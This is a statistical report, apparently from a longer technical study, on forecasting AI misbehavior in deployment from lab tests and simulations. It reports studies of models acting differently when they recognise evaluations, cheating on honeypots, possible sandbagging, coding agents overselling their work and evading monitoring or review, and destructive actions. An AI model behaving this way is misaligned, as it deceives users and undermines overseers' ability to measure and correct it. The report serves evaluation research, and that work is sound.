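For deployment simulation, the forecast serves as the lab rate. GPT-5.4's field rates were typically higher than the forecasts. The average factor over the 20 categories is about 1.5, or 1.3 without calculator hacking, and the median is 1.2. The 11 categories of disallowed content average 1.5. The other nine average only 1.07 without calculator hacking, because large errors in both directions cancel. For example, the simulation predicted less than half the actual rate of fabricated facts but overestimated concealed uncertainty by more than a third.

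The spread is 0.80 with calculator hacking and 0.51 without it, so one category in 20 accounts for more than half of the variance. There is reason to keep it in, even though Williams and colleagues suspect a technical cause that they have since fixed, because the next release could have a technical problem of its own. The table compares three ways to describe the scatter. The last column gives the chance that a category would deviate from the average, in either direction, by at least as much as calculator hacking did.

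| Distribution of log factors | Average factor | 95% range around it | Chance of so large a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, without calculator hacking | 1.3 | 2.7-fold | 1 in 20 million |
| Normal, all 20 categories | 1.5 | 4.8-fold | 1 in 1,100 |
| t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, all 20 | 1.3 | 4.1-fold | 1 in 200 |

A developer who drops the outlier gets narrow ranges that practically rule out a miss as large as the one just observed. With 20 categories per release, the t-distribution implies a miss that large in about one release in ten. Twenty data points aren't enough to tell whether four degrees of freedom is right, since only one of them is far from the rest.

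Sampling noise accounts for part of the spread. The smoothed forecasts are consistent with a sample of about 200,000 simulated replies, in which the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 would correspond to two flagged replies. Averaging the sampling variances for all categories except calculator hacking, and subtracting that average from the observed variance, lowers the spread from 0.51 to about 0.42. Noise cannot explain the gap for calculator hacking, where the forecast corresponds to about three flagged replies and the actual rate would have produced about 70.

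The two earlier releases help show whether these errors persist. For the nine disallowed-content categories with published rates, the average factor was 1.33 for GPT-5.1, 1.43 for GPT-5.2 and 1.34 for GPT-5.4. The factors for individual categories varied much more between releases than these averages did. The factor for violent wrongdoing went from 1.4 to 4.0 to 1.0, and the factor for self-harm went from 0.9 to 3.8 to 0.7. Harassment was the exception, at 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7.

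Splitting this scatter into components gives estimates of zero for both lasting differences between categories and differences between AI models, so the whole spread of about 0.55 is residual. With Challenging Prompts, by contrast, most of the variance was between categories. A hierarchical model would therefore keep a separate factor for each category of Challenging Prompts, but for the simulation it would pull the categories strongly towards a common factor of about 1.4. Three releases are too few to rule out small lasting differences between categories in the simulation, and the steady factor for harassment suggests that there may be at least one.

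### Carrying the previous factor forward

A developer who has just measured the previous model's field rate can also simulate that model on its own conversations and compare the two rates. If the simulation underestimated the old model by half, it may well do the same for the new one. The developer can correct for this by carrying the old factor forward:

forecast = old field rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate)

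For hate, GPT-5.2 had a field rate of 17.8 per 100,000 and a simulated rate of 14.3. GPT-5.4 had a simulated rate of 25.1, so its forecast field rate is 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or 31.2 per 100,000. This forecast is closer to the actual rate of 39.0 than either the uncorrected simulated rate or GPT-5.2's field rate.

Over the nine disallowed-content categories, carrying the factor forward had a typical error of 1.4-fold for GPT-5.4, compared with 1.5-fold for the simulation alone and 1.65-fold for the previous field rate. But it was closer than the simulation alone in only four categories, further away in four and tied in one. The same calculation for the two earlier releases ranks the three methods differently each time.

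| Release | Previous field rate | Simulation alone | Factor carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Each method was best for one release. Over all 27 forecasts, carrying the factor forward (1.66) is no better than using the simulation alone (1.64), so its advantage for GPT-5.4 could easily be luck. Results also vary less between methods than between releases.

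Carrying a factor forward also adds noise from two more measurements. The sampling variance of the logarithm of the forecast is roughly

1 / old field events + 1 / old simulated events + 1 / new simulated events

whereas the simulation alone has only the last term. For common categories the extra terms are negligible. For extremism, GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 0.8 per 100,000 is about one flagged reply and GPT-5.4's 1.3 is about two, so the ratio between them means very little. GPT-5.1's result shows the same problem. GPT-5's field rate for extremism was only 0.1 per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.1 was about 11 times too low. Without extremism, the typical error for GPT-5.1 falls from 1.8 to 1.4, the same as for the simulation alone.

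In the hierarchical model, carrying the factor forward gives full weight to the previous model's factor and none to the others. Differences between categories do not last, which suggests pooling the factors instead. Multiplying all of GPT-5.4's simulated rates by 1.37, the average factor over the two earlier releases, reduces the typical error from 1.48 to 1.41. That is almost as low as the 1.39 from carrying each category's factor forward, and it requires no simulation of the old model. For GPT-5.2, using GPT-5.1's average factor lowers the typical error slightly, from 2.11 to 2.04.

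Carrying a factor forward is more attractive when the simulation software has just changed, because the old average no longer applies. The developer can rerun the old model with the new software and compare its results with the new model's. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the simulation counts for such a calculation for coding agents, but not the field rate. In the simulation of internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A developer with a field rate for Sol would multiply it by 34/73, or 0.47, to estimate Astra's. If the two counts were independent, sampling noise alone would give this ratio a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.70.

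The method also assumes that both models respond to the simulation in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If awareness makes a model behave better, Sol's factor would be too low for Astra. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model showed such awareness and still found about 57% fewer serious flags. This result is reassuring, but the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't state in its reasoning.

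### Zero failures in the lab

A developer could also carry a factor forward with Challenging Prompts, by replacing the simulated rates with test scores. In the seven categories where both models had failures, the typical error for GPT-5.4 is 1.66-fold, which is worse than repeating the previous field rate. The method gives no usable forecast in the other two categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of trials and GPT-5.4 failed none, so the forecast is 13.2 × 0 / 7.7, or zero, but the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000. For extremism, neither model had any failures, so the forecast is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

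Adding half a failure to the count keeps the forecast above zero but doesn't make it accurate. The non-violent wrongdoing test seems to have about 300 prompts, since that number fits OpenAI's later scores and reproduces the regression's forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. Half a failure in 300 prompts is a lab rate of 0.17%. Multiplying that rate by 1/530, the average factor for the earlier models, gives a forecast of 0.3 per 100,000, which is 36 times too low.

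Partial pooling treats the zero as a count that could have several causes. If GPT-5.4 had GPT-5.2's field rate and the usual factor, its lab rate would be about 7% and the test would produce about 21 failures. Seeing none is strong evidence that the field rate has fallen, the factor has risen, or both. The hierarchical model divides the change between the two based on how much each has varied before.

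The three earlier models can supply all the numbers for this calculation. Between releases, the log field rate typically changed by about 0.6 in categories other than extremism. The spread of a new factor around its category's average, including uncertainty in that average, was about 0.75. Combining these with zero failures in 300 trials gives a median forecast of 5.3 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 15. In the hierarchical model, the zero corresponds to a field rate about 2.5 times lower than before and a factor about four times higher.

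| Forecast for non-violent wrongdoing | Per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Factor carried forward, raw counts | 0 |
| Average factor, with half a failure added | 0.3 |
| Published regression | 0.7 |
| Partial pooling | 5.3 (1.9 to 15) |
| GPT-5.2's field rate | 13.2 |
| Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | 11.4 |

Partial pooling reduces the regression's 16-fold error to about 2-fold, and its interval includes the actual rate. Ignoring the test would have given an even smaller error, because the field rate hardly changed and almost all of the change was in the factor. Using a t-distribution for the factors would move the forecast toward the actual rate.

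The revised scores suggest that GPT-5.4's result was less surprising than it looked. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 a failure rate of 0.7% for non-violent wrongdoing, instead of 7.7%. At 0.7%, a test with 300 prompts would be expected to produce about two failures, and would produce none about one time in eight. The large fall in the lab rate may therefore have come mostly from changes in the test or in the version of GPT-5.2, and no choice of distribution can fully correct for such changes.

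The extremism test is too small to measure such rare behavior. All four models passed every prompt, yet their field rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. OpenAI's later scores are consistent with a test of 53 prompts. GPT-5.4 had the highest field rate, which would correspond to a lab rate of 1.4% at the average factor for the other categories, about 1/310. A model with that lab rate would pass all 53 prompts nearly half the time, so GPT-5.4's perfect score is compatible with its field rate.

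Here the hierarchical model has to rely on earlier field rates. If extremism's own large changes are included, log field rates typically changed by about 0.9 between releases. Starting from GPT-5.2's 0.8 per 100,000, this gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 4.8, which barely includes the actual rate of 4.6. The range is too wide to be very useful, but the regression's forecast was 0.1, with no indication that it could be 46 times too low.

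OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT contained no calculator hacking, so applying the earlier transfer factor would predict a deployment rate of zero. With no flags in N replies, the 95% upper limit on the simulated rate is about 3/N, or 1.5 per 100,000 for 200,000 replies. If the simulation were as inaccurate as it was for GPT-5.4, the deployment rate could still be as high as 31 per 100,000, close to GPT-5.4's actual rate. OpenAI has changed the simulation software since then, so an error that large is less likely, but a zero result doesn't show how accurate the new software is.

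## Experiments that compare tests with real conditions

The Challenging Prompts factor for hate rose almost ninefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the published rates aren't enough to determine why. OpenAI may have changed the test, users may have changed what they asked for, or the newer model may have reacted differently to prompts that looked like a test. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time.

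It helps to split the transfer factor into two parts:

transfer factor = T × B

T is how often the tested situation arises in real use, divided by how often it arises in the test. B is the model's misbehavior rate in that situation in real use, divided by its rate in the test. Suppose every trial puts a warning in an agent's path, and the agent ignores it in 10% of trials. In real use, one task in 200 contains such a warning, and the agent ignores 5% of them. T is then 1/200, B is 1/2 and the transfer factor, T × B, is 1/400. The small factors for Challenging Prompts probably come mostly from T. Field counts measure only the product, so they can't separate a change in B from a change in T. Comparing tests and real use in matched situations isolates B.

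### Six agents facing similar decisions

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, examines long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. For each model, it compares performance in the evaluation with performance on production decisions that test a comparable distinction. Because the agent faces a similar choice in both settings, the comparison doesn't depend on how often such choices arise.

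All six models succeeded less often in evaluation than in production, some of them substantially less often. B was therefore below one, and a developer who used the evaluation's failure rate to forecast failures on similar decisions in production would have predicted too many. Hsu and Arnesen call the direction of this difference unexpected. The more common worry is that a model will behave well in a test and worse afterwards.

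The same ten-point gap in success rates can correspond to different values of B. If failures fall from 20% in evaluation to 10% in production, B is 0.5, but if they fall from 60% to 50%, B is 0.83. The comparison also relies on the description of the two settings as "comparable". Warnings might be clearer in production, or the way around them less tempting, and either difference would lower B even if no model could recognize a test.

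The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. With only six models, that pattern could easily have another cause, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's objective had a large effect, and correct and incorrect statements moved the success rate in opposite directions.

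This makes sense if an agent responds to an obstacle according to what it thinks the test rewards. It has a reason to work around a restriction if it expects a test of persistence, and to stop if it expects a test of obedience. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar split in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a harmful request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries.

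The finding that an announcement alone had no significant effect does not rule out a large effect on models that don't already suspect a test. Suppose an announcement would lower an unsuspecting model's success rate by 20 points, but the model already recognizes 80% of the trials as tests. The announcement can then change behavior only in the other 20%, so the average falls by 4 points, which could fail to reach significance in a modest sample.

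The intervention also took place entirely within evaluations. It shows that a stated objective can change an agent's behavior there, but not that mistaken objectives cause the whole gap between evaluations and production. A developer cannot close the gap simply by telling every model the correct objective, because that would coach the model and might raise its success rate above its rate in production.

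### Awareness can push the rate up or down

Other experiments have found the effect that Hsu and Arnesen didn't. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that in tests for covert harmful behavior, removing a model's awareness of the test made such behavior more common and adding awareness made it less common. B would be above one for these tests. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, describe how awareness can either reduce or increase misbehavior. A model that recognizes a test may try to pass it, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

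A simple formula combines the two possibilities. Let a be the share of trials that the model recognizes as tests, and let r be its misbehavior rate in those trials divided by its rate in the others. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, and nothing else differs between the settings:

B = 1 / (1 − a + a × r)

When the model recognizes 80% of trials as tests, B is 1.67 if recognition halves its misbehavior and 0.56 if recognition doubles it. So the same awareness rate can give forecasts that differ threefold, depending on r. The assumption about real use seems reasonable for stated awareness. In a March 2026 study with Apollo, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of internal Codex conversations.

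The same study followed o3 through a capabilities-focused part of its training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on those tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI also ran two versions of a question-answering test, telling the model in the first that a high score would block its deployment and in the second that a low score would. The awareness rate rose during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

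In the hierarchical model, an equal rise in awareness across all tests would be part of the AI-model effect. If awareness rises only in tests with a particular incentive, the rise is largely part of the remainder, so field counts from other categories can't correct for it.

More awareness also didn't reliably go with less misbehavior. Between the end of that training and release, both fell in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the question-answering test, both rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI gave the model alignment training in between, so an analyst can't estimate r from these numbers, but they do show that the direction of r can't be inferred from the awareness rate.

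The stated rate can also be too low. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the improvement in the log test reflects better motives or a model that has learned not to write down its metagaming. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, another 2026 conference paper, found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. It warns that monitoring a model's output will miss awareness that the model acts on but doesn't state.

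### One added line and two versions of Claude

A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong suggests that r can change sharply between versions of one model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

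| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 1.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 4.9 |

The ratio is the rate without the line divided by the rate with it. It isn't a transfer factor, because both conditions are tests and Fable 5.2 may have suspected it was being tested even without the line. But it shows how a transfer factor measured on one model could be wrong for a newer one. A developer who measured a ratio of 1.08 on Fable 5.1 and applied it to Fable 5.2's 7% rate with the line would predict cheating in 7.5% of runs without it, but the actual rate was 34%.

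On the log scale, the two ratios differ by 1.5. The OpenAI chat models in the previous section had an AI-model spread of about 0.35, which implies a standard deviation of 0.5 for the difference between two models. A difference of 1.5 would be three times that standard deviation.

The experiment probably exaggerates the change, because it tests only the change in wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work, which makes a large effect more likely. The measurements were expensive, so the post covers only that change and one honeypot, which was obvious and unusual. peralice calls the work "very tentative" after only a couple of days of research, and later withdrew the original title, which had described the model as paranoid.

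The result also conflicts less with Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears to, because the added line mentions a benchmark and includes the fact that it measures behavior, which gives the model part of the objective. Testing a line that mentioned only a benchmark would show which piece of information mattered.

peralice's other tests suggest that Fable 5.2 had become better at avoiding honeypots without becoming more honest in general. On a benchmark of such environments, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its scoring, however, Fable 5.2 did exploit them, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If the two models also cheat equally often in real use, Fable 5.2's transfer factor for the honeypot benchmark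 is three times that of Opus 5.5, and its better score is no reason to expect less cheating.

peralice at first mistook the remaining cases of cheating for false alarms because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly, but materially, from those in its code.

Anthropic's own figures show a much smaller change in awareness between these versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's automated audits, in which a judge scores whether a model internally treats the situation as a test in a way that affects a real choice. The share of transcripts with a high score was 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are the same underlying models as Fable 5.1 and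 5.2, respectively, with more permissive safeguards.

As a rough illustration, putting these shares and the r values from the forum experiment (0.93 and 0.21) into the formula gives a B of 1.03 for version 5.1 and 1.52 for version 5.2. If only the awareness share had risen, B would still be 1.03, so nearly all of the increase comes from how the newer model responds to awareness. An awareness share of 43% is of little use for forecasting without r, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting almost nothing about the direction or size of the model's response.

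### Smart-home tasks on real devices

A test can also mislead when the model believes the scenario is real, because the scenario may still poorly match the setting in which people will use the model. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a LessWrong post, calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured such a mismatch for software that controls a home.

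Researchers ran the same commands in a simulator called SimuHome and on real lights in a live home, then judged both runs by the same criteria. A camera recorded the lights, but its evidence counted only after tests showed that it could distinguish on from off. In one set of 240 trials with fixed commands, the simulator passed every trial, but in 42 of them (17.5%) the camera showed the real light in the wrong state when checked. All 42 failures occurred when the light was checked within a quarter of a second of a command to switch it off. Once the lights had settled, none of the 240 trials failed.

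The table shows failures on real equipment among trials that had passed in the simulator. An AI agent chose the commands in the middle column, and the last column covers an office and a second home with different equipment.

| Criterion for success | Fixed commands | AI agent | Two other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| State is correct when the command reports completion | 240 of 240 | 32 of 32 | 0 |
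| Software shows the correct state at the check | 20 of 240 | 4 of 32 | 0 |
| Camera sees the correct state at the check | 42 of 240 | 12 of 32 | no short-delay verdicts |
| Camera sees the correct state after settling | 0 of 240 | 0 of 32 | 0 |

The simulator had no failures, so the transfer factor's denominator is zero. If the 240 trials were a random sample, the simulator's failure rate would be below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, and the factor for the camera's check would be at least 14. But the 17.5% depends on the delays that Zhan and colleagues chose, and an agent that always waited a second before checking would presumably have far fewer failures. They cite a similar effect inside SimuHome, where delaying the check by three seconds raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%.

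The other two sites had no failures because their software reports a new state only after the device has confirmed it. The simulator doesn't represent this difference between products, so its factor would vary between homes even with the same agent and commands. A developer's single field rate averages over all such installations.

A second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with SimuHome on every trial that both could judge and so missed the same failures. Requiring both to pass lowered the share of missed failures from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because this excluded the quarter of trials with the shortest delay, which the second simulator couldn't judge. This supports the earlier doubt about estimating scatter from how much test suites disagree.

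Past failures on real devices were more useful. Zhan and colleagues estimated the risk for each criterion, direction of command and type of device path, using the same half-a-failure prior as Williams and colleagues. They fixed these estimates in advance and applied them to a new setup in which a door sensor controls a lamp. The estimates were more accurate than a simpler forecast based on the device path alone in all 11 sessions. But a table of each device's own delays was more accurate than the estimates in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. All 11 sessions took place in one home, and six of those eight produced identical results, so the sessions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

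### Consequences for the hierarchical model

These experiments rule out a prior that forces the transfer factor to be always above one or always below it. OpenAI's agents failed less often in production than in evaluation, while real lights failed where simulated ones had passed. For a test whose situations are about as common as in real use, a prior for μ centered on zero (a factor of one) with a standard deviation of 1 would allow either result. For a test made of rare situations, T moves the center far below zero, but B can still raise or lower the factor from there.

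The comparison of Fable versions is also a reason to use a wider AI-model spread than the 0.35 that OpenAI's four chat models suggest. Raising the spread to 1, with the remainder still at 0.53, would widen the 95% range for a new model's factor in a familiar category from 3.5-fold to about 9-fold in each direction. One honeypot isn't enough evidence to set a particular value, but the four chat models all come from a single series, so 0.35 isn't justified for a model that responds to tests in a new way.

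A developer can check for such a change before release by running trials with and without a statement of the test's purpose. With 200 trials in each condition, the 95% interval would be about 2.8 to 8.3 for Fable 5.2's ratio of 4.9, and about 0.9 to 1.3 for Fable 5.1's ratio of 1.08. These intervals don't overlap, so the developer could tell the versions apart without field data. The ratio can't be used directly as a correction, because nobody knows how closely the trials without the statement resemble real use. But if it differs greatly from the predecessor's, the developer has a reason to trust the old transfer factor less and to use the wider spread.

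Efforts to reduce evaluation awareness can also shift the factor. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists methods such as making tests more like deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations during training, and suppressing awareness directly. If a developer adopts any of these between two releases, the lab rate changes but the field rate may not, so the analyst should mark the change with a covariate.

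Some evidence also suggests that improvement on a well-chosen test carries over to real use, which would mean a positive slope in the link. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. The company reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behavior in production. But it also rebuilt its monitoring during the pause, and without separate rates for each change, an analyst can't tell how much of the improvement the tests predicted.

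## Counting misbehavior by agents in real use

A field count needs a numerator (y), an exposure (N), a known sampling rule so that the analyst can tell whose use the rate describes, and a grader with measured rates of misses and false alarms. OpenAI's ChatGPT counts come with an exposure and a sampling rule, but they leave out coding agents. The best public counts for agents come from coding sessions that developers chose to share, and the rates differ so much between groups of users that no single rate describes field use as a whole.

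### Transluce's count of coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organization Transluce, covers two kinds of misbehavior in about 8,600 real sessions. Overselling is when the agent makes its work sound more complete or better verified than the record supports. Monitor evasion is when it weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

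Some of the sessions came from open-source developers, through a public dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The others came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

| Misbehavior | Source | Sessions | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
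| Overselling | SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling | Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions using a detailed rubric for each behavior. Another Claude model drafted the rubrics from a description and annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote them where necessary. They then tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labeled by hand. After several revisions, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements, and revised the rubrics again.

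Most of these checks start from sessions that the grader flagged, so they are better at finding false alarms than misses. Transluce doesn't report the grader's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) or its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags), but the results from Transluce's own traffic indirectly limit the latter. The 0.0% rate of severe flags for monitor evasion there means at most one in 3,671 sessions, which would be unlikely if the false-alarm rate were above about 0.13%. False alarms therefore can't explain the 1.9% rate in public sessions unless they are far more common there.

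Missed cases are harder to rule out. If people read 300 unflagged public sessions and found no severe monitor evasion, up to 1% of unflagged sessions could still contain it, and the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. Transluce also found lies of omission difficult to detect, because the grader has to check the whole transcript to confirm that the agent left something out.

The 1.9% corresponds to about 95 cases, and 41 of them came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review. When cases cluster by user, the variance of the logarithm of the rate is roughly

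Σc² / (Σc)²

where c is the number of cases from each user. Transluce's breakdown by user accounts for 76 cases. Even if each of the others came from a different person, the variance would be about 0.2, the same as for five independent events. The 95% interval would then be about 0.8% to 4.6%, instead of 1.6% to 2.3% for independent cases.

The sampling rule is also a problem. SWE-chat contains only sessions from developers who installed a particular logging tool and published the logs, and by September 2026 about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own code repository. Baumann and colleagues warn that if a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the session never reaches the dataset. If developers abandoned one session in ten, and 10% of those contained severe monitor evasion, the rate over all sessions would be 2.7% instead of 1.9%. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown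 specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) explain that statistical adjustment can't correct this kind of selection in an opt-in sample without strong assumptions.

### A level for the deployment setting

Overselling was about 6 times as common in the SWE-chat sessions as in Transluce's, and monitor evasion was about 21 times as common. These gaps are too large for clustering alone to explain. An agent with one lab rate would therefore have a different transfer factor for each group of users, so the hierarchical model needs another term:

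δ = μ + category effect + AI-model effect + setting effect + remainder

A setting is a combination of users, tasks and product. With two settings, the estimated spread is the difference between their log rates, divided by √2. This gives 1.3 for overselling and 2.2 for monitor evasion, while the spread between AI models on Challenging Prompts was only 0.35. Two settings are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that who uses an agent and for what may matter more than which version they use.

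Differences between the AI models may still explain part of the gap. Transluce breaks the rates down by model only for SWE-chat, where Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for nearly four-fifths of the sessions. It also warns against comparing models within SWE-chat, because developers use different models for different tasks. A hierarchical model can't separate the effect of the AI model from the effect of the setting unless the same AI model appears in several settings.

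Another part of the gap may come from differences in opportunity. Many coding sessions involve no monitoring or review, so the agent has nothing to evade. Suppose half of the public sessions and a tenth of Transluce's contain such a check. The rates per session with a check would be about 29% and 7%, which would shrink the gap from 21-fold to about 4-fold. Most of the difference would then lie in T (how often the situation arises) and less in B (how the agent behaves when it does). Counting only sessions with a check as exposure would make monitor evasion easier to compare between settings.

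A developer's overall field rate is an average over settings, weighted by how much each is used. If half of an agent's sessions resembled SWE-chat's and half resembled Transluce's, the overselling rate would be 20.2%. If the share resembling SWE-chat then fell to a fifth, the rate would drop to 11.5% and the overall transfer factor would fall by 43%, even though the agent's behavior within each setting had not changed. A forecast for a new release should therefore estimate each setting separately and combine the estimates using the expected mix of users.

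Settings can also affect some kinds of misbehavior more than others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 public sessions from code editors and the command line. There were 0.132 episodes of misalignment per turn in editors, where developers tend to work closely with the agent, and 0.051 on the command line, where they delegate larger tasks. Multiplying each setting's rate by each category's share of that setting's episodes gives rough rates by category. Faulty code was about 7 times as common per turn in editors as on the command line, but violations of a developer's explicit constraints were only about 1.7 times as common. A model that assumes the setting changes every category's rate by the same factor would therefore fit these data poorly.

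Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objects to it in the conversation. Developers who watch every edit presumably object more often, so closer attention may account for part of the higher rate in code editors. This measure would also undercount misbehavior by agents that work unattended.

The sessions aren't independent either. The chance of misalignment in a repository's next session was 52% if the current session contained any, and 34% otherwise. About 5,800 of the sessions come from SWE-chat and probably overlap with those that Transluce graded, so an analyst shouldn't treat the two studies as separate evidence.

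### Incident reports without an exposure

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, from sources such as GitHub issues and Hacker News. The site labels them "Reports, not verified events". A language model sorted the reports into categories, and a report can belong to more than one. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. METR, an evaluation organization, keeps a much smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone.

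Such collections help developers decide which kinds of misbehavior to look for, including some that no test suite covers. But, like the Agent Incident Registry, they lack an exposure, and nobody knows what share of misbehavior people report. The expected number of reports is

reports = N × q × ρ

where ρ is the reporting probability, the chance that a misbehavior ends up in the collection. Suppose the 3,607 reports came from 100 million sessions, with at most one misbehavior per session. If people reported one misbehavior in 100, the field rate would be 0.36%. If they reported one in 1,000, it would be 3.6%, and at one in 10,000 it would be 36%.

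*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) addresses the same problem in tuberculosis counts from Brazil. A high rate with little reporting produces the same counts as a low rate with thorough reporting, so the analyst needs either complete counts for some places or an informative prior on the reporting probability. Separate studies estimated that Brazil's health system detected 84 to 91% of cases, which allows a fairly narrow prior, but nobody has comparable estimates for AI agents.

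Even a very large collection of reports adds little to the hierarchical model if the prior on ρ is wide. If an analyst is 95% sure that ρ is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the natural logarithm of ρ has a standard deviation of about 1.2 and a variance of about 1.4. This uncertainty carries over to the log field rate. Even if the exposure were known exactly, the 3,607 reports would have less weight than a single misbehavior found in a properly sampled audit.

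The reporting probability also seems to depend on how severe the harm is. About 3.4% of the incidents in Reward Hacking in the Wild are severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. In the coding sessions, Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%. The share is about 50 times as high in the reports, but this ratio is very rough because the definitions differ and Tang and colleagues' grader agreed with experts on the severity of damage only 64% of the time. Still, it makes sense that people are more likely to complain publicly about deleted files than about an exaggerated progress report.

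An audit of a random sample from the same group of users could provide the missing information. If the audit measured the field rate for one category, the analyst could estimate ρ for that category and then use later reports to track changes in that rate. This would work only while people's reporting habits stayed the same, and a widely publicized incident could easily change them.

### How grader errors distort the transfer factor

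Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of lab trials and 5 of every 100,000 field turns, so the true transfer factor is 1/2,000. The grader catches 90% of misbehavior and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and q the true rate, then

measured rate = s × q + f × (1 − q)

In the field, the grader finds 4.5 of the 5 misbehaviors and adds 10 false alarms, for a measured rate of 14.5 per 100,000. In the lab, it measures a rate of 9.0%. The apparent transfer factor is therefore about 1/620, more than three times the true value. Almost all of this error comes from false alarms in the field. Missed cases lower both rates by the same proportion, so their effect cancels in the ratio as long as the grader's sensitivity is the same in both places.

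Solving the equation for q gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here it gives (14.5 − 10) / 0.9 = 5 per 100,000, the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction when the grader is a language model, with s and f estimated from outputs that people have also labeled.

When misbehavior is rare, it is hard to measure f, the grader's false-alarm rate, precisely enough. If people confirm that 20,000 replies are harmless and the grader flags 2 of them, the estimate of f is 10 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 36. The corrected field rate could then be between zero and about 15 per 100,000. With a million harmless replies and 100 false alarms, that range would still be 2.6 to 7.1 per 100,000, even if the measured rate and the sensitivity were exact.

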